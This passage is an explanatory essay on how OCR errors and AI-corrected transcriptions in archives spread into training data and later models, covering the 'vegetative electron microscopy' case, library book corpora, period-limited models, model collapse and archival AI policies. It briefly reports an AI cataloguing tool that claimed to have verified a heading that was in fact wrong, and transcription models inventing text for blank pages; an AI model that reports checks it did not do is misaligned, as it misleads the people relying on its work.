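Suppose an archive has two million transcribed lines and learns that version 1.1 of its language model modernized spellings. That version corrected 600,000 of the lines, and volunteers later edited 45,000 of those. If the archive kept a complete history of each line's changes, it can restore the recognizer's text or run a better corrector on the other 555,000, and ask people to recheck the 45,000. Without that history, it has to leave the errors or redo all two million lines and overwrite the volunteers' work.

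Marks can also guide improvements before anyone finds a fault. Ridge points out that an institution might use an adequate tool to meet a legal deadline for accessibility, or because it considers a possibly inaccurate description better than none. It could then record which fields were "good enough for the time" and return to them later. If it also recorded the tool and version, it could see where a newer model might make a large difference.

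Researchers can use these marks to exclude machine-produced text. A historian of spelling could leave out every line that a language model had corrected, and people choosing training data for new models could do the same.

Marking text as AI-generated can prompt a check even when nothing in the text suggests one is needed. In an example from Bryant and Dortmund, an AI tool supplied the catalogue heading "Bukowski, Charles, 1920-1994" and reported that it had verified the heading. The authorized heading was just "Bukowski, Charles". The longer version looks more careful, so a cataloguer might well accept it, but a note that it came from AI could lead someone to look it up.

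That note helps only if someone acts on it, because marking a transcription doesn't correct its errors. If all 2.3 million pages of the Revolutionary War pension files were labeled machine-generated, readers could easily ignore the label, and it would not help them decide which pages to compare with the images. More specific information would be more useful. According to Ridge, the French national library's Gallica shows the public its OCR error rates, so readers can at least see when a text is poor. A family historian who saw the note "surname not checked" would know exactly what to look at.

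A label can't help someone whose search misses the page, but the search engine could use the stored history to match spellings more loosely in lines that nobody has checked.

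## Machine-altered text as training data for later models

Developers train language models partly on text from scanned books, journals and newspapers. A model may repeat a misreading from that text in an answer or a draft article, where it can reach people who never use the archive. Similar models also transcribe and correct scans, so the misreading can eventually return to the archive.

### A nonsense phrase in 22 papers

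Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to image very small surfaces. "Vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, but the phrase had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025, according to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025).

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has two likely origins, neither involving a language model. One is a scanning error. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across the page joins them. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers, proposed this explanation, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Snoswell and colleagues trace the error to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological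 Reviews*.

The other likely origin is a mistranslation. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, and most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran. A later item in Retraction Watch's *Seven years after ‘noncompliance’ finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025) suggests that a Farsi typo may explain the phrase better than careless use of AI.

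To test whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues had them continue snippets of the 1950s papers. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations were all versions of the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it.

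| Step | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Software merged two columns | The words stand side by side on the scanned pages | Well supported |
| Someone confused two Farsi words | A one-dot difference, and papers from 2017 and 2019 | Plausible, but inferred |
| Language models learned the phrase | They complete snippets with it | Shown for several models |
| They learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages | OpenAI named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3 | Inferred |
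| Models put it into later papers | It became more frequent in the 2020s | Not shown for any one paper |

Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* describes these tests as seemingly proving Magazinov right, but other explanations are possible. GPT-3 is much larger than GPT-2, so it may have been better at memorizing rare phrases. The two Iranian papers also came out before GPT-3, so the model could have learned the phrase from them without training on the merged columns. Testing other lines from the same old pages would help distinguish these explanations. If a model also ran the rest of the left column into the right, it had almost certainly trained on the faulty scan.

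The evidence is weakest for the claim that models introduced the phrase into papers. A Russian chemist first reported the phrase in November 2022, after finding it in a paper already published in a Springer Nature journal. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so ChatGPT can't have written the phrase in that paper. GPT-3 could have, since it was already available to developers, but a mistranslation or copying from an earlier paper would explain the phrase just as well.

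Publishers responded differently. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review and several other concerns besides the odd wording. MDPI issued a correction changing the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper it appeared in was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later corrected it.

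The published tests cover models only up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024. Results from current models would be harder to interpret because the web now contains many articles about the phrase, and a model could complete it from an article that calls it nonsense. A more informative test would be to have a model draft the methods section of a materials paper and see whether the phrase appears.

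Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and consider such errors nearly impossible to remove. They are right that a simple keyword filter would also delete the articles exposing the mistake, including their own. But they did not test whether a model trained on corrected scans would still produce the phrase, so their view that it will persist is a guess.

People noticed this error because it is absurd to anyone who knows microscopes. The method also works only for phrases that somebody already suspects. If merged columns produce a sensible sentence, or a recognizer turns "Hewett" into "Hewitt", nobody has a reason to look for an error.

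### Nearly a million library books

Libraries now also deliberately supply text for training. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, with about 242 billion tokens. Google scanned the books under an agreement that began in 2006, and its OCR software produced the text. About 60% of the volumes in the wider Harvard collection date from 1820 to 1920.

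The books come with two automatic quality scores, one from Google and one from a program called OCRoscope. Both average about 88, but scores vary widely between volumes. The two scores differ by about 10 points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and Cargnelutti and colleagues could not fully explain the gap.

OCRoscope uses a language detector to judge whether each piece of text is likely to be valid, so a score of 88 does not mean that 88% of the characters are right. A page of garbled letters should score low, but "Hewitt" passes, as does "vegetative electron microscopy", because every word in it is good English. Cargnelutti and colleagues inspected random samples and found the words generally satisfactory, but acknowledge that the scores are hard to verify without the scans.

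The team also made a second version of the text for 859,999 of the volumes. Plain OCR output breaks lines where the printed page did and mixes page numbers and chapter headings into the sentences. The language model Phi-4 labeled 235,168 lines from 5,000 pages as paragraph text, heading, page number and so on. The team trained a much smaller model on most of those labels, and it matched Phi-4's labels on 71% of the rest, which measures agreement with another model rather than with a person. The team then used the small model's labels, along with rules about position and punctuation, to rejoin the text.

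The small model was especially poor at spotting page numbers. It identified about 7 million in 335 million pages, or one for every 48 pages, although most printed books number nearly every page. Many page numbers therefore probably remain in the middle of sentences.

Releasing the original OCR text beside the processed version was a sound decision. If the processing deleted a real heading because it looked like a running title, a user can find it in the original. Column names beginning with "gen" identify data that the team's software generated. The team also marked 41,366 volumes as probable near-duplicates without removing them, so each user can decide whether to keep two editions of a book.

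The original OCR text is still machine-generated. At launch, Cargnelutti and colleagues postponed the public release of the scans, though they offered to share them with researchers and libraries. Someone who downloaded only the dataset could compare the two versions of the text but could not check either against the scanned pages.

One of their measures might also favor modern spelling. It scores how efficiently a current OpenAI model's tokenizer divides a text, and a low score often indicates tables, music or bad OCR. But a tokenizer built mostly from modern text will probably split "widdow" into more pieces than "widow". A developer who discarded every book below a certain score could lose faithful transcriptions of old spelling along with the garbled pages.

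### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers train language models only on historical text, so that the models don't know what happened later. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one they built, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus has 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, and 97.7% of them come from Institutional Books, a collection of Harvard's scans. Nearly all the errors the model could have learned therefore come from those scans.

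Luo and colleagues first cleaned the text by rejoining words that OCR had split at the end of a line and dropping fragments with a high proportion of capitals or symbols. They also removed later additions, such as ownership stamps reading "Harvard College Library". Other researchers' earlier model of nineteenth-century London had learned to reproduce one such addition, "Digitized by Google".

This kind of cleaning can remove historical evidence along with the noise. Luo and colleagues also deleted the title-page lines that give a book's price and its publisher's address. These lines don't help a model learn to write, but they are part of the original book and would be useful to a historian of the book trade. A rule against capitals could similarly remove inscriptions and posters. Such losses are not a fault in a training corpus, provided nobody later mistakes it for a faithful edition of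 the books.

A larger model, talkie, shows how much OCR errors can hold a model back. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In separate experiments, they compared models trained on different transcriptions of the same old texts, with the same amount of computing:

| Transcription used for training | Learning efficiency compared with human transcription |
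|---|---|
| Conventional OCR | 30% |
| Conventional OCR, cleaned with simple search-and-replace rules | 68% |
| Human transcription | 100% |

The efficiency figures, which are averages over 63 tests, give developers a strong reason to want cleaner text, and vision-language models are the obvious tool for producing it. Levine and colleagues found these models more accurate than conventional OCR but also "prone to hallucinate modern facts into our corpus", which defeats the purpose of building a model meant to contain no knowledge of anything after 1930.

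Contamination from modern text is much easier to notice in a model with a strict cutoff date than in an ordinary one. If a transcription of a 1910 newspaper mentions something from 1950, a general-purpose chatbot trained on it shows no sign of the error, because it knows about 1950 anyway. But when talkie, whose cutoff is before 1936, was asked who was president of the United States that year, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering of documents that were modern or had modern additions, such as an editor's introduction. Nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it came from a modern footnote or from a modern fact that a transcription program had made up.

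Levine and colleagues are developing their own OCR system for old documents and plan to retranscribe talkie's whole corpus. The winning team in the HIPE-OCRepair competition instead trained a model on old text from the French national library to correct OCR output.

### Transcribing pages in order to train on them

Much writing exists only as PDFs, many of them scans. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) estimate in *olmOCR* that PDFs could supply trillions of tokens of good training text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on 260,000 pages, some handwritten or badly scanned, from more than 100,000 PDFs found on the web. The model is designed to transcribe each page in natural reading order, which should prevent errors like "vegetative electron microscopy", where words from separate columns are joined.

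Retranscribing all 394 million scanned pages of the Harvard collection would cost only about $75,000 at the rate Poznanski and colleagues give, $190 per million pages. It would probably remove many misread letters and merged columns.

It would also introduce another kind of error, invented text. One olmOCR model made up text for blank pages until Poznanski and colleagues found the cause and retrained it. Suppose that 2% of Harvard's pages are blank and that a model fills one blank page in a hundred. The new corpus would then contain about 79,000 pages of correctly spelled but invented text. Garbled OCR slows a model's learning, but the model rarely learns a false fact from it, because "Hewctt" doesn't look like anyone's name. Fluent text is easier to learn from, so its errors do more harm.

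### When corrected text makes the next transcription less accurate

A single wrong fact in a training corpus may do little harm, but normalization is more worrying because it changes many words in the same way. Ehrmann and colleagues stress that historical documents are primary sources, so OCR correction should not generate text freely. A corrector that changes "widdow" to "widow" across a million pages leaves every sentence true but removes evidence of how people spelled. Anyone who later uses that text to find out when "widdow" went out of use will get too early a date.

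The effect can also feed on itself. In the earlier example, "Hewitt" was nine times as common as "Hewett", which tipped the reading when the ink was faded. Now suppose that a language model corrects a county's registers and changes half of the genuine Hewetts to Hewitts. The next transcription model learns its expectations from the corrected text, and the cycle repeats. (As before, the image favors "Hewett" by 50 to 1 in sharp ink and by 3 to 1 in faded ink.)

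| Rounds of correction | Hewetts per 100 such names in the training text | Chance given to "Hewett" in sharp ink | Chance given to "Hewett" in faded ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 85% | 25% |
| 1 | 5 | 72% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 56% | 7% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 39% | 4% |

After three rounds, the model would write "Hewitt" even where the clerk's *e* was clear. Nobody has observed this in a real archive, and the example exaggerates the danger. A general model learns surnames from far more than one county's registers, and the best current models transcribe clear writing much more faithfully than this. But the direction of the change is realistic. Each round slightly lowers the probability the model assigns to the rarer spelling, so the handwriting has to be clearer for the model to transcribe that spelling correctly.

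Machine-altered text can also push later models towards older forms. Models inserted medieval letters when transcribing eighteenth-century Russian books, a tendency that *Quid est VERITAS?* calls over-historicization. A later model trained on those transcriptions could learn to treat the letters as normal for the period.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is a more general loss of variety, which occurs when each generation of a model learns only from the output of the one before. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is simple enough to show why. Draw n numbers from a distribution with variance σ², fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from that curve, and so on. The usual fitted variance is

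s² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the sample. The numbers always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean μ. Exactly how much closer follows from the identity

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

On average, the left side is nσ² and the last term is σ². The middle term must therefore average (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected fitted variance of σ²(1 − 1/n). Every generation loses the same fraction again, so after t generations the expected variance is

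σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, which leaves 37% after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰). The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average.

Rare items can disappear altogether. If one name in a hundred is Hewett, a random sample of 100 names has a 37% chance of containing none. If a model learned only from a sample without the name, neither it nor later models trained on its output could recover the name.

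Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the problem famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits of different colors. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every generation, the decline was much smaller.

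Critics replied that developers don't discard all existing human writing each time they train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each model generation's output to the existing training data instead of replacing that data. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error then stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models and image models gave consistent results.

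The bell curve behaves the same way. If each new batch of n numbers is added to all the earlier ones and the next curve is fitted to the whole pool, generation j is expected to lose only 1/(nj²) of the variance. With n = 100, the first generation loses 1%, the second 0.25% and the tenth 0.01%. The losses shrink so fast that the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original.

Keeping the original data prevents a runaway loss, but the added text can still do harm. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), finds that when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even a small share can stop a larger training set from improving the model. An archive that mixes true and invented transcriptions has a similar problem, because adding more of the same mixture doesn't reveal which pages are wrong.

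Collapse is probably the least urgent of these risks for archives. As long as the page images survive, each new transcription can draw on original evidence, which the collapsing models lacked. Recordings on decaying tape are a possible exception. If a tape becomes unplayable and nobody has copied the sound, later models will have only its machine transcript to use.

A model can learn one wrong phrase, such as "vegetative electron microscopy," from varied human writing and repeat it without losing variety in the rest of its output. The phrase is therefore not an example of collapse, though people sometimes discuss the two together.

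### Recognizers that learn from their own transcriptions

Smaller training loops are routine in archives. Few collections come with verified transcriptions, so project staff often transcribe some pages with software, correct the output by hand, and train the software on the corrected text.

*Handwritten Text Recognition of Historical Argentinian Census Documents* (2026), Ledin's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes training a model on corrected machine transcriptions of the 1895 census, which covers almost four million people and has thousands of different handwritings. The project started with 15 transcribed pages and an open vision-language model called Chandra. In three rounds, the model transcribed 24, 32 and 31 pages, historians helped correct them, and the corrected pages went into the training data for the next round.

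The character error rate was 28% in the first round, 30% in the second and 11% in the third. Corrected output did not account for all of the last improvement, because before the third round Ledin also added 33 pages from an older Argentinian census and replaced a file format that had been causing many errors. On 14 pages set aside for the final test, the model got 12% of characters wrong, and names were among the fields it transcribed worst.

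Some of the model's mistakes were modern spellings, such as "Ramirez" and "Martinez" where the census had "Ramires" and "Martines". The correctors restored the *s*, so retraining taught the model the original spellings. If they had left the *z*, the next round of training would have reinforced the modern spellings.

The corrected pages contained errors too. On one page, the ground truth gave a person's age as 68, but the image showed 62, as the model had read it. On another, the ground truth included a marginal note that wasn't on the page, an error Ledin discovered only during the final analysis.

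Mistakes that correctors overlook also distort the test, because Ledin took the test pages from the same process of machine transcription and correction. Suppose a model misspells 40 surnames in 100 and the corrector fixes 20. The other 20 errors stay in the ground truth and count as correct because they match the model's output. The measured error rate is then 20%, although the true rate is 40%. Slips like a wrong age raise the measured rate, since they count against a model that read the page correctly.

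Ledin also trained a second model to correct the first one's transcriptions. The first model's error rate was below 0.5% on the pages it had trained on, so those pages gave the corrector almost no errors to learn from. That left 12 pages for training, and the corrector nearly doubled the character error rate on the evaluation pages, from 10% to 19%.

In full self-training, a model learns from its own output on new pages, without a person transcribing them first. This can work well. Ledin reports that a project on the Paris censuses of 1926 to 1936 used the method to lower its character error rate from 7.08% to 2.66%. It probably works because correct readings of a letter resemble each other while misreadings vary, so the model learns more from what it got right. By the same reasoning, self-training should not fix a mistake that the model makes every time, such as always writing "Ramirez".

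Machine output can enter training data even when the result looks like careful human work. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) used about 195,000 images of printed lines to train recognizers for eighteenth-century books. For 62,000 of them, people corrected the output of an earlier OCR program. For another 68,000 lines, software matched page images with existing transcriptions and discarded unreliable results. Both are sensible ways to get a large training set, and the project deliberately kept the original spelling. Still, an accurate description of this ground truth would have to mention that some of it began as OCR output.

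### Keeping a way back to the page

The most useful precaution is to keep the images and every earlier version of the text, because even bad OCR can help reveal later errors. If a program from 2005 read a surname as "Hewctt" and a new model reads "Hewitt", the *c* suggests that the original letter was rounded, which is a reason to check the image.

A developer filtering by provenance data could leave out all text that a machine had produced or altered, but very little historical text would be left. Without its two collections of scanned books, TypewriterLM's corpus would shrink from 54 billion tokens to about 335 million, 0.6% of its size. Separating kinds of machine text makes more sense, since a historian of spelling needs raw OCR but someone training a chatbot might prefer corrected text. Both filters depend on the provenance marks having survived, and neither would have caught the merged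 columns, which came from an ordinary scan.

Transcribing the images again can repair such faults and is now cheap. The new transcription may introduce errors that are harder to notice, so an archive could compare it with the old text and first check pages where one version is much longer or where names or dates differ. The new text will not affect models that have already finished training, and copies of the old text may remain on the web, where the next crawl could collect them.

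Some archives want to control whether models train on their holdings. Lo (2026), in *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol*, proposes the rule "No access without control." Developers can't realistically remove a particular document's influence from a trained model, so the protocol by default bars the use of archival material to train general-purpose models. It allows exceptions only if the model's output can be traced to individual items and the archive can stop further use.

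The protocol gives preference to systems that search the collection when someone asks a question, because the archive can correct or withdraw a document later. It also allows narrow models that the archive can shut down. Answers must cite the item, with the page or timestamp where available, and uncertain transcriptions must be labeled. A system that can't supply the citation should decline to answer or give only the part it can support.

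The preference for search makes sense for correcting errors. If an archive fixes Mary Hewett's burial year in its database, the assistant can give the right answer the same day, while a model that learned "1712" in training may go on repeating it. The citation rule offers less protection than it appears to. An assistant that answers "1712" and links to the correct page of the register meets the formal requirements, even though the page reads 1742. The protocol forbids citing an item that doesn't support the statement, but a program that checks only the transcription will find "1712" there and accept the citation.

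The protocol also doesn't directly govern public-domain material that is free of donor agreements, community practices and ethical restrictions, which probably includes most of Harvard's million books. And a contract can't bind a web crawler's operator who never signed it. Common Crawl, for example, didn't need an agreement with an archive to collect a badly scanned journal article.

Strict terms may even make models less accurate. If archives withhold carefully checked transcriptions while old OCR of similar material stays on the open web, models will learn from the worse text. Cargnelutti and colleagues argue for the opposite policy, in which libraries publish their collections with good documentation so that developers have something better to use. For private letters or the records of a vulnerable community, Lo's caution seems right, because keeping a donor's trust matters more than improving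 a model's spelling. For printed books long out of copyright, Harvard's approach will probably do more to reduce errors, especially if Harvard also releases the scans.
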